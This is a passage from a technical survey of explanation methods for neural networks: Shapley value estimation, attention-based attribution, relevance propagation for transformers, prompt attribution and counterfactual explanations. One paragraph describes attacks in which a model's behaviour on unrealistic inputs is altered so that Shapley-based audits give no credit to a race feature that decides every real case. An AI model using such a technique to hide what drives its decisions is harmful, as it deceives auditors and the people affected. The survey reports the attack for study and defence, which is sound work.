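Computing Shapley values directly requires evaluating v for all 2^d sets of features, which is more than a billion sets for 30 features. A general shortcut for networks is unlikely, because Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that the problem is intractable for sigmoid networks even when the features are independent.

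Programs therefore estimate Shapley values by sampling. One approach adds the features one at a time in random orders and records how much each addition changes the output. Each order takes about d evaluations of v and gives one estimate per feature. KernelSHAP samples masks and fits the regression to them. Lundberg and Lee found that it needed fewer evaluations for similar accuracy than the order-sampling method they compared it with. The estimates from both approaches vary from run to run, as LIME's do, but with enough samples they converge on the Shapley values for the chosen v.

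#### Faster versions for networks

Deep SHAP uses DeepLIFT's backward pass. Lundberg and Lee treat the network as a chain of small components, compute Shapley values for each component, and use DeepLIFT's multipliers to combine them. The result would be exact if the whole network were linear and the features independent.

For the small network, the shortcut gives DeepLIFT's 2/3 and 1/3 instead of 1/2 and 1/2 if the weighted sum and the ReLU are separate components. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022), which compares 24 algorithms, accordingly lists Deep SHAP as biased but free of random variation, meaning it gives the same answer every time, but that answer needn't be the Shapley value.

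Deep SHAP averages the explanations when it is given several baselines. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows that this averaging is correct for Shapley values with independent replacement, and that using one average input as the baseline is equivalent only for linear models. GradientSHAP, a gradient-based version, averages gradients between random baselines and the input, as Expected Gradients does. Its attributions for the small network would also approach 2/3 and 1/3 with the single baseline (0, 0). Both shortcuts give reasonable attributions, but calling their output "SHAP values" hides the difference from exact Shapley values.

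### What does "absent" mean?

A network can't run on part of an input, so v(S) needs a rule for filling in the missing features. Three rules are common.

| Rule | Definition of v(S) | What fills the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | f(xS, x'rest) | The same chosen values every time |
| Independent replacement | Average of f(xS, Xrest) | Values from other cases in the data, whatever the present features are |
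| Conditional replacement | Average of f(X) given XS = xS | Values that plausibly occur together with the present features |

Papers also call independent replacement "marginal" or "interventional", and conditional replacement "observational". The two give the same results when the features are statistically independent, which is rare in real data.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example in which they differ. The model is f(x1, x2) = x1, so it ignores x2. In the data, the two features are always equal, with both 0 half the time and both 1 half the time. The table shows the explanation for the input (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the fixed baseline.

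| Rule | v(none) | v(x1) | v(x2) | v(both) | Value of x1 | Value of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Independent | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Under conditional replacement, x2 = 1 implies x1 = 1, so v(x2) is 1. As a result, x2 gets as much credit as x1, even though the model uses only x1.

#### The fixed baseline

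A fixed baseline is the simplest rule, but its meaning can depend on how the data is coded. Chen, Covert and colleagues describe a linear model whose inputs include a person's gender. With an all-zero baseline, a man's gender contributes 0 if male is coded as 0, but −10 if male is coded as 1, even though the models for the two codings make identical predictions. An average baseline avoids this problem in a linear model, but it represents a person who is half male and half female.

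#### The case for independent replacement

Janzing and colleagues argue that an explanation should describe what the model does with its inputs. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the program. Those numbers cause the output, and an analyst can change one without changing the others, however the characteristics are related in the real world. This corresponds to independent replacement. On their view, giving credit to x2 in their example is wrong because changing x2 cannot affect the output.

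Copying the missing values from other rows of the data is also much easier to compute than conditional replacement, which needs rows that match the present features. There may be no such rows. As Chen, Covert and colleagues point out, few people in a dataset are exactly 5.879 feet tall. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) found conditional Shapley values highly sensitive to such gaps in the data.

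The usual remedy is to use a second model that either generates plausible values for the missing features or learns to predict the original network's output from partial inputs. The explanation then depends partly on the second model's errors, which are hard to measure because the true conditional averages are unknown.

#### The case for conditional replacement

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) object that independent replacement combines values from unrelated cases. It might pair one person's height with another's weight, producing someone who could not exist. The network never trained on such inputs, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary.

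They tested this with synthetic data in which 5 of 20 features made some cases outliers. A tree-based detector found the outliers perfectly. An explanation counted as wrong unless it gave those five features the largest values. With independent replacement, about a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Conditional replacement did far better, but the researchers knew the exact distribution of the data, which people with real data don't.

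Frye and colleagues also trained a network to predict income from census data, then adjusted it to depend less on the sex column. The two networks made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data. Independent replacement gave sex a value of zero in the adjusted network, while conditional replacement gave similar explanations for both networks.

That result supports either side. If the adjusted network infers sex from other columns, the zero accurately describes how it uses the sex column. But someone checking for discrimination would want to know that the predictions still track sex. Conditional replacement reveals this, although it can't show whether the network reads sex from its own column or infers it from others.

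A stronger objection to independent replacement is that an attacker can deliberately deceive it. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes attacks on models that decide real cases solely from a sensitive feature such as race. The attacker changes only how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs, which are the ones independent replacement uses to test it. The sensitive feature then gets no credit, even though it determines every real decision.

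#### Choosing between them

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the purpose. Someone refused a loan wants to know which inputs to the bank's model would change its output, so the explanation should be true to the model. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares about the data and would want to see every gene that carries relevant information.

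Their experiments agree with this. In the loan test, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set them one by one to their averages. The ranking from independent replacement lowered the predicted risk fastest. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model like theirs, a feature's independent Shapley value is exactly the change caused by setting that feature to its average. The gene test is more informative. They simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a linear model that used only a few genes from each correlated group. Conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes than independent ones did.

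Researchers still disagree about whether to replace features independently or conditionally. *shapr* calculates conditional values and warns that independent replacement can mislead when features are strongly dependent. *InstaSHAP* (2025) also favors conditional replacement. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists another rule, which fills in missing features according to a causal diagram, but such diagrams are rarely available. There is a stronger case for independent replacement when the claim is about what a network computes, provided that the network's outputs on spliced inputs can be trusted. Conditional replacement is the right choice for claims about what information the predictions carry.

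### Masked images are unlike the training data

That condition often fails for photographs. Ordinary photographs don't contain grey squares or greyed-out superpixels, so training does little to determine how a network responds to them. If the score falls when a grey square covers a dog's face, the cause may be the missing face or the added square.

Masks can also introduce misleading evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a network may classify an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background as a balloon. Blurring avoids sharp edges, but it can leave enough information for a good classifier to recognise what was blurred. The swirls on the cup show that an optimiser will exploit such weaknesses.

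A generative model can fill the hole with realistic content, which amounts to conditional replacement. But given a dog's body, it will probably generate another dog's face. The score then barely changes, so the face is assigned little importance even if the network relied on it. Gradient methods only partly avoid unrealistic inputs. A plain gradient is computed at the original photograph, but Integrated Gradients also evaluates darkened copies of it.

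### How many times must the network run?

Perturbation usually takes far more computation than a gradient.

| Method | Runs of the network for one explanation |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 forward and 1 backward |
| Integrated Gradients | 20 to 300 forward and backward |
| Optimised mask | 300 forward and backward |
| Occlusion, 64-by-64 square moved 8 pixels at a time | 441 forward, plus the original image |
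| LIME | 1,000 to 5,000 forward |
| RISE | 4,000 forward for VGG-16, 8,000 for ResNet-50 |
| Shapley values by sampling orders | About d forward per order and baseline |
| Exact Shapley values | 2^d forward per baseline |
| Deep SHAP | 1 backward per baseline, plus forward runs |

The occlusion figure is for a 224-by-224 image. Independent replacement multiplies the number of runs in Shapley sampling, since 1,000 masks with 100 replacement rows each require 100,000 runs. In 2016, LIME took about ten minutes to explain one prediction of Google's Inception network. Except in mask optimisation, the runs do not depend on one another, so a program can process many of them in parallel.

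RISE is still used despite the computation it requires. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) runs it with 4,000 masks as a control for methods that use a network's internals. If such a method is no more faithful than RISE, using the internals has not improved faithfulness.

#### Learned explainers

A learned explainer is a second model trained to produce explanations. Training takes many runs of the original network, but each new explanation then needs little computation. FastSHAP is a learned explainer for conditional Shapley values. *InstaSHAP* uses an additive model for the same purpose. The model's output is a sum of simpler functions of the features, so the Shapley values are available immediately.

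In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) train an explainer for image networks to order pixels so that the class probability falls quickly when the highest-ranked pixels are removed and rises quickly when they are added to a blank image. They don't train it to imitate another attribution method, because the explainer could inherit that method's biases. Ranks change in jumps, so ranking has no useful gradient. During training they replace it with a smooth approximation, which lets the error pass back through the fixed image network to the explainer.

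After training, the explainer scores every pixel in one forward pass. A user can adapt the resulting map to a particular image with a few gradient steps. Schinagl and colleagues report better results than existing methods, especially for vision transformers, where many methods score only coarse patches.

The explainer is trained to do well on standard tests of faithfulness, so a good score on those tests is weaker evidence for it than for a method that never trained on them. The explainer also learns from masked images and could pick up the network's odd reactions to them. To discourage this, the training uses regions instead of single pixels and varies the grid. Each image network needs its own explainer, so the approach is worthwhile mainly for explaining many predictions of the same network.

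## How are transformers and language models explained?

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, so an analyst first has to decide which output to explain. Transformers also contain attention layers, which multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. The propagation rules for weighted sums don't cover such products.

### Which output, and which units?

The narrowest output to explain is the logit of one token. This suits a one-word answer, but in longer text a token may depend mainly on what the model has just written. For example, after "New", the token "York" depends little on the prompt.

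A word's logit also reflects many reasons for choosing that word. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) therefore applies explanation methods to the difference between the logits of two verb forms. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the difference between the logits of "are" and "is" isolates the choice between plural and singular, so most of the relevance should fall on "keys".

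For a whole answer, *ContextCite* (2024) uses the probability of the full response R = (r1, r2, ...), given a context C and a question Q:

p(R | C, Q) = p(r1 | C, Q) · p(r2 | C, Q, r1) · ...

If a response has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, the product of those probabilities is about 7 in ten billion. Programs therefore usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The analyst keeps the response fixed, changes the context, and measures how probable the response would still be.

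Explaining a language model also requires choosing which units of the input to score. A gradient method returns one derivative for each number in a token's vector, and Arras and colleagues describe two ways to combine these into one score for the token. If the vector is (2, −1) and the derivatives are (0.5, 1), the absolute derivatives add up to 1.5, while gradient times input gives 2 · 0.5 − 1 · 1 = 0. The first score measures how sensitive the output is to the token, and the second measures the token's net contribution.

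An analyst can add up token scores over sentences or documents, or remove a whole sentence at once. The two methods can give different results because the words in a sentence interact.

### Can attention weights serve as explanations?

An attention layer computes three vectors for each token: a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight of token j in the update of token i, and the resulting output, are

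Aij = softmax over j of (qi · kj / √d)

oi = Ai1 · v1 + Ai2 · v2 + ...

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so they look like a ready-made attribution. But a token's contribution also depends on its value. Suppose two tokens have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and values of 0.1 and 5. The output is 0.09 + 0.5 = 0.59, and the token with a tenth of the attention supplies 85% of it.

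The best-known dispute about attention concerns a design older than the transformer. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and combine the results through a single attention layer. They ranked the words by attention weight and by gradient, then measured how well the two rankings agreed (0 means no relation, 1 means identical order). Agreement averaged 0.37 for film reviews and only about 0.1 for newsgroup posts on hockey and baseball. When they replaced the recurrent layers with a layer that processes each word separately, agreement rose to about 0.65 on both.

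Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent layers cause the mismatch. The vector at each position contains information from surrounding words, so a high weight on a position needn't mean that the word there mattered. The same problem arises in transformers, where every layer after the first works on vectors that already mix information from several tokens.

They also randomly shuffled the attention weights of trained networks, which often had little effect on the output. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the altered weights emphasised "was", yet the predicted score stayed at 0.01. In diabetes records, however, altering the weights did change the prediction for positive cases, probably because a few words decided them.

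Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the weak correlations but reject the argument from altered weights. Jain and Wallace overwrote the attention weights separately for each text, although the network computes them with a component trained together with its other layers. An average film review has 179 tokens that feed into a single score, so unsurprisingly many sets of weights produce the same score, and the existence of an alternative set doesn't show that the original explanation is wrong.

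One test of whether the networks needed attention gave every word the same weight. This lowered the F1 score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles and from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes records. Because the score barely fell on the news articles, altering the weights there could hardly have made a difference.

In another experiment, Wiegreffe and Pinter imposed fixed attention weights on a simpler model that processes each word without its context. The weights came either from the original network or from an adversarial one they had trained to make similar predictions with very different attention. The table shows the simpler model's F1 scores.

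| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weight for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights beat uniform weights on every dataset, so they carry information about which words are useful. But on the anaemia records, the adversarial weights did just as well. The experiment doesn't establish faithfulness, because a word can help the simpler model even if the original network didn't rely on it.

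In *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), Jasmijn Bastings and Katja Filippova conclude that researchers who want to measure how much each input token mattered should use methods designed for that purpose, such as gradients and relevance propagation. This advice holds whichever side is right about attention, since neither experiment shows that attention weights measure each token's contribution.

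### Attention rollout

A transformer has many attention layers, and the weights of one layer cover only one step. Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema introduced attention rollout in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) to combine them. Most transformers run several attention computations, called heads, side by side in each layer. Rollout averages the heads' weights into one matrix A, mixes it with the identity matrix I, and multiplies the results over all L layers:

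Â = 0.5 · A + 0.5 · I

Rollout = Â(L) · ... · Â(2) · Â(1)

The identity matrix represents the residual connection, through which each token keeps its existing vector when a layer adds new information.

For example, a two-layer network reads the text "not good ." and predicts from the last token. Each row below lists the weights on "not", "good" and the full stop, in that order.

| Layer and token | Attention weights | After mixing with the identity |
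|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, "not" | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Layer 1, "good" | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.4, 0.6, 0 |
| Layer 1, full stop | 0, 0.2, 0.8 | 0, 0.1, 0.9 |
| Layer 2, full stop | 0, 0.8, 0.2 | 0, 0.4, 0.6 |

In layer 2, the full stop gives no attention directly to "not", but it draws 0.4 from the position of "good", which already contains information from "not". That 0.4 splits into 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.16 for "not" and 0.4 · 0.6 = 0.24 for "good". The other 0.6 splits into 0.06 for "good" and 0.54 for the full stop. Rollout therefore assigns 0.16 to "not", 0.30 to "good" and 0.54 to the full stop.

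Much of the full stop's high score comes from the assumption that every token keeps exactly half of its old vector. Rollout also ignores the value vectors and the small networks between attention layers. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats it as a description of how attention spreads information, not as an exact account of how the token vectors change. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* points out that rollout doesn't depend on the class, so for a photograph of a dog and a cat, it returns the same map for both classes.

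Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and computes how much could flow from each input token to the output. It is far slower than rollout. For n tokens and d layers, they estimate that rollout takes roughly d · n² steps and attention flow roughly d² · n⁴.

#### Adding gradients

Gradients make attention maps specific to a class or token. If w is the gradient of the chosen class or token's score with respect to an attention layer's output, then token j gets its attention weight times w · vj, where vj is its value vector. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026) applies this to image transformers, and Grad-ELLM, from *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026), applies it to language models. Both methods soften the attention weights first, so the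 scores no longer match the network's exact computation.

Su and Luo keep the negative scores, while Grad-ELLM sets them to zero. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, their map for "tusker" is positive on the elephant and negative on the zebra, and the map for "zebra" reverses the signs. They tested faithfulness by removing image patches in order of score. On ImageNet, their method scored 0.382, compared with 0.269 for rollout. A similar method that discards negative scores scored 0.369, so keeping them seems to help more with reading the map than with this test.

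### Relevance propagation through attention

*AttnLRP* supplies the rules that relevance propagation needs for products, softmax and normalisation.

#### Products

An attention layer outputs a sum of products Aij · vj. AttnLRP first divides the output's relevance among these products in proportion to their size, as in an ordinary weighted sum. It then splits each product's relevance equally between the attention weight Aij and the value vj.

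Suppose the weights are 0.75 and 0.25 and the values are 4 and −4. The products are 3 and −1, so the output is 2, and its relevance is also 2. Each product's relevance is split equally between its weight and its value, so the first weight and value get 1.5 each and the second get −0.5 each. This equal split is the Shapley value of a product with a zero baseline, since a product is zero unless both factors are present.

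Earlier work by Ameen Ali and colleagues treats the attention weights as constants instead. All the relevance then goes to the values, so the explanation covers what the layer copied but leaves out why it gave some tokens more weight.

#### Softmax

If softmax turns the inputs xi into weights si, and the weights have relevance Ri, the inputs get

xi · (Ri − si · (R1 + R2 + ...))

This equals gradient times input for that step. In the example, inputs of 1.1 and 0 produce weights of about 0.75 and 0.25, whose relevances are 1.5 and −0.5. The first input gets 1.1 · (1.5 − 0.75 · 1) = 0.82 and the second gets 0. Total relevance falls from 1 to 0.82, and an implicit bias absorbs the rest. *AttnLRP* justifies this loss by noting that softmax returns equal positive weights even when all its inputs are zero.

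This rule depends on the actual values of the softmax inputs, although softmax itself depends only on the differences between them. Inputs of 0 and −1.1 give the same weights as 1.1 and 0, but the rule assigns the 0.82 to the second input instead of the first. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore get different attributions, as with other forms of relevance propagation.

#### Normalisation

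Normalisation layers divide each token's vector by a measure of its size. Doubling the vector leaves the result almost unchanged, so the relevance that gradient times input assigns to the vector's entries sums to almost zero. Ali and colleagues avoid this by treating the divisor as a constant and passing each entry's relevance through the layer unchanged. AttnLRP adopts their rule and derives it from a Taylor expansion around zero.

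#### How well it works

*AttnLRP* tests its method by removing tokens or image patches from most to least relevant, and then in the reverse order. The score is the area between the two curves of the model's output, and a higher score is better.

| Method | Image transformer, ImageNet | Llama 2, film reviews | Llama 2, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
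| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Rollout with gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

On both language tasks, rollout did worse than random scores. AttnLRP did best throughout, but for images most of its advantage comes from the gamma rule in the linear layers. With that rule, the version with constant attention weights reaches 6.06. The new attention rules matter more for language models, where neither version uses the gamma rule.

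AttnLRP takes about as much computation as one backward pass. KernelSHAP scored 4.71 on the image transformer, but it needed too much computation to run on the language models.

### Position and software

Attention alone treats its input as an unordered set, so transformers add information about each token's position. Without it, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would look the same. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier versions of relevance propagation lose the share of relevance that belongs to position.

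Some transformers add a position vector P to the token's vector E before the first layer. Bakish and colleagues divide the relevance of each entry of the sum between E and P in proportion to their values. If one entry has E = 3, P = 1 and a relevance of 2, the token gets 1.5 and its position gets 0.5. Many recent language models instead rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. For these models, their method assigns half of the relevance of each rotated vector to the rotation and records that half separately for each layer.

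They prove that leaving out the position vectors breaks conservation, and report better results than AttnLRP on text and images. But the final token score sums only the positive parts, so it can't show evidence against the output, and the published scores needn't add up to the logit.

Relevance propagation has also been awkward to use because each new architecture needed its own code. In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) define rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, instead of for whole layers, so the method works on any network built from these operations without special code. Across 15 architectures, including a speech recogniser and a network without attention, the rules covered 99.92% of 31,465 operations.

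One obstacle to relevance propagation was that deep-learning software stores only the values it needs to compute gradients. The derivative of a + b is 1 for both inputs, so the program discards a and b, although relevance propagation needs them. Lee and Millan Arias postpone dividing the relevance until the program can recover these values from earlier operations. For addition, they suggest dividing relevance between the inputs according to their absolute size. This hides negative contributions, a flaw that Bach and colleagues showed for linear models.

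The software matched or slightly outperformed specialised versions on several models. For the language model Flan-T5-large, the most relevant token lay inside the correct answer for 95% of the questions tested. The models had between 100 million and 1 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

### Which parts of the prompt produced the answer?

Language models often answer from documents that a search system has placed in the prompt. *ContextCite* explains such answers with a surrogate model like LIME's. It removes random sets of sentences from the context, records how probable the original answer remains, and fits a linear model to the log-odds of that probability. A penalty on the size of the coefficients sets most of them to zero, on the assumption that an answer depends on only a few sentences. This sparsity reduces the computation needed, and 32 masked versions of the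 context can be enough.

A linear surrogate can't distinguish redundant sentences from sentences that are needed together. Suppose two sentences both state when a company was founded, so either is enough for the answer. With all four masks weighted equally, each sentence gets a coefficient of 1/2. If instead one sentence names the founder, the other gives the founder's birthplace, and the question needs both, each sentence still gets 1/2. Adding an interaction term z1 · z2 separates the cases: the output is z1 + z2 − z1 · z2 in the first and z1 · z2 in the second.

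Interactions are hard to identify because there are so many possible ones. A prompt with 1,000 units has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. SPEX, a method that Justin Kang, Landon Butler and colleagues introduced in 2025, assumes that only a few interactions matter. It chooses the masks with techniques from signal processing and error-correcting codes, so that it can identify those interactions in a limited number of runs. Its successor, ProxySPEX, fits boosted decision trees to the model's outputs on masked prompts and extracts the interactions from the trees. It relies on the observation that when a large group of units interacts, smaller groups within it usually do too, and it needs about a tenth as many runs as SPEX.

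A sentence can get a low score even if the model used it, because the model may have learned the same fact in training and would then give the same answer without the sentence.

#### Models that return only text

Many commercial models don't provide the probabilities that *ContextCite* requires. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) instead train a separate model on prompts and responses (*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*).

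1. They collect responses from the target model.
2. They train a surrogate to distinguish genuine combinations of prompt and response from mismatched ones.
3. They train a smaller network to select the prompt sentences that best match a chosen response sentence, while leaving sentences that match it poorly.

The new method needs 20,000 queries to collect its data, but no more to produce explanations. The paper's version of LIME needs 1,000 queries per prompt, so the new method uses fewer queries in total after 20 prompts. But its explanations come from patterns across many responses, not from removing sentences from the prompt being explained, so they are predictions about influence that need to be tested on the model itself.

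### How faithful are explanations of generated text?

Most tests check whether the selected text is both sufficient and necessary. Rezaee and colleagues run the model once with only the selected sentences and once without them. They measure how strongly each output supports the original sentence, then subtract the second result from the first. A faithful explanation should give a large positive difference.

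They measure support in several ways. One is to have a separate language model judge whether the new text implies the original sentence, and another is to use the probability of the original sentence. The table shows the differences for biographies that two models wrote from lists of facts.

| Explanation | Llama, implication | Gemma, implication | Llama, probability | Gemma, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
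| Random sentences | −0.244 | −0.283 | −0.180 | −0.130 |
| Matching words | 0.060 | 0.180 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| LIME | 0.131 | 0.250 | 0.421 | 0.421 |
| Trained surrogate | 0.108 | 0.228 | 0.124 | 0.204 |
| Model's own selection | 0.066 | 0.289 | −0.147 | 0.014 |

Rezaee and colleagues say that their surrogate does better than the models' own selections, but Gemma's own selection scores higher than the surrogate on implication. On probability, word matching beats every other method by a wide margin, which makes sense for a task in which the model largely copies facts. The ranking therefore depends on how one measures support.

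Huang and Chan found a flaw in Soft-NS and Soft-NC, two established measures of sufficiency and necessity. Both measures keep or blank out each word at random, using its attribution score as a probability, so methods with higher average scores keep more words. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and Integrated Gradients kept 18, and the random scores got the better sufficiency result, 0.132 against 0.089.

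Huang and Chan's correction raises all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that every method keeps the same share of words. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 average 0.37. With α = 0.5 they become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which average 0.53, and their order stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and compute the area under the resulting curve.

One study compared eight methods with random scores on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, using five datasets. On sufficiency, every method beat random scores on average for both models, but none was clearly best. The results on necessity were weaker. For one model, Grad-ELLM averaged 0.919 and random scores averaged 0.779, but three methods, including raw attention, did slightly worse than random. For the other model, all averages were between 0.490 and 0.520, with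 random scores at 0.499.

The advantage over random scores appeared mostly when the test kept or removed more than half of the words. Huang and Chan suggest that the models may need a lot of context, or that the methods may rank the most important words badly. As with masked images, the gaps left by removed words may also cause some of the change in output.

### Tracing one prompt through internal features

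Relevance propagation also scores the units inside a network. *AttnLRP* describes a small language model, Phi-1.5, that completes "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". One of the most relevant units was active on texts about cold. When the researchers switched it off and strongly activated a unit related to sweets, the model wrote about a candy store instead. But single units are often hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things.

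Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used attribution graphs in 2025 to explain language models' outputs. They trained a replacement for the small networks between a model's attention layers. The replacement represents those networks' computation with a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time and many of which have a recognisable meaning. For a given prompt, they hold the attention weights and normalisation divisors constant and add correction terms so that the replacement reproduces the original model's output exactly. The effect of one active feature on another is then linear, and the graph shows the strongest effects from the input tokens to the chosen output.

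In one example, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features in the original model with California features, the answer changed to "Sacramento". An attribution over the input would have highlighted only "Dallas", "state" and "capital", and would not have shown the intermediate step, Texas.

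The correction terms represent whatever the learned features missed, and the graph doesn't show what these terms compute. Without them, the best replacement for a smaller test model predicted the same next token as the original for only about half of a varied set of prompts. Because the attention weights are held constant, the graph also can't explain why the model moved information from one token to another, the same gap Ali and colleagues left in relevance propagation. The Anthropic researchers estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

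## Which local explanations do more than score the input?

A heatmap scores what is in the input. Other local explanations address what a heatmap can't show: what would have to be different for the output to change, which training data led the network to respond as it did, and what pattern the network detected in a highlighted region. Language models can also write out reasons for their outputs.

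### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have altered the output. For example, it can show someone who was refused a loan what income would have been enough, whereas an attribution shows only that their income counted against them.

Wachter and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wrote the search for such a change as an optimisation problem. The network's weights stay fixed, and the search looks for an input x' that minimises

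λ · (f(x') − y')² + d(x, x')

Here y' is the desired output and d is the distance from the original input x. The search repeats with larger values of λ until the output is close enough to y'. For tabular data, they suggest dividing each feature's change by that feature's typical spread and adding up the absolute values. Minimizing this distance tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

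One test of counterfactual explanations used a network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. One Black student had an exam score of 28 and a below-average prediction. According to the counterfactual, the prediction would have been average if the student had scored 33.5 and been white, so the prediction depends on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of many possible changes. The counterfactual also depends on how the search measures distance from the original input. With an unscaled squared distance, the search raised the same student's grade average from 3.3 to 5.3, far outside the normal range.

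The network f(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) shows two further difficulties. To lower its output at (2, 1) from 1 to 0.5, the sum of the inputs must fall from 3 to 0.5. Lowering x1 by 2.5 does this, as does lowering x1 by 1.5 and x2 by 1. Both involve the same total change, so there is no single closest counterfactual. The function is also flat at (2, 1), so the gradient gives the search no direction. Wachter and colleagues start the search from several random points and keep the best result, or offer several results as alternatives.

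#### Why the search goes wrong on images

For image networks, the smallest change that flips the output is usually an adversarial example, an alteration that people can't see. A 224-by-224 colour photograph contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose they range from 0 to 1 and the score is a weighted sum of them, with weights of about 0.01 in size. Shifting every number by 0.01 in the right direction moves the score by about 15. Erasing a smile would be much more informative, but it may be a larger change by the chosen distance measure.

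Adversarial images almost always lie outside the range of realistic images, as *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) found. One remedy is therefore to search only among images that a generative model can produce. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) adjusts a short code z, which a generator G turns into an image. To raise a score, it repeats the step

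z ← z + η · ∇f(G(z))

where η is the step size and the gradient is with respect to z. Other methods use diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) describes how one of them, ACE, adds noise to each trial image and removes it again, which filters out fine adversarial patterns.

Realistic images don't fully solve the problem, because a network can also respond erratically to small realistic changes. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann et al., 2025) trained a second network to imitate the one being explained. If a counterfactual changes the original network's prediction but not the imitation's, it probably exploits a quirk of the original's weights. The table shows results for two face classifiers. For the smile classifier, the paper added a small copyright-style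 mark, correlated with smiling, to the photographs.

| Method | Blond hair: flipped the original | Of these, also flipped the imitation | Smile with mark: flipped the original | Of these, also flipped the imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 51% | 80% | 34% | 56% |
| DiME | 92% | 64% | 89% | 12% |
| FastDiME | 75% | 52% | 58% | 15% |
| SCE | 91% | 98% | 94% | 100% |

SCE is their own method, and it searches on a smoothed imitation of the network, which gives it an advantage in a test that also uses an imitation. But the smoothing does help the search. On simple pictures of squares, SCE flipped every prediction with smoothing and only 2% without it.

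SCE also changed the prediction from "blond" to "not blond" in two ways, by darkening the hair or by adding a beard. A heatmap of the original photograph might have highlighted the chin, but it couldn't have shown a beard, because the photograph had none.

Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, object that a separate generative model ignores the features the classifier has learned. Their method moves an image's feature vector in a straight line across the boundary between two classes, and a trained network turns points on that line into images. When they simply rewarded closeness to the original, this network learned to produce adversarial images, so they required the distances between images to be roughly proportional to the distances between feature vectors.

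To detect adversarial counterfactuals, they blurred each one and classified it again. The model still assigned 99% of the handwritten digits to the target class, compared with 79% for the best earlier method. For clothing, the figure was also 99%. But when they looked at three clothing examples just past the boundary, they judged two to be adversarial, so the blur test evidently misses some cases.

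### Influential training examples

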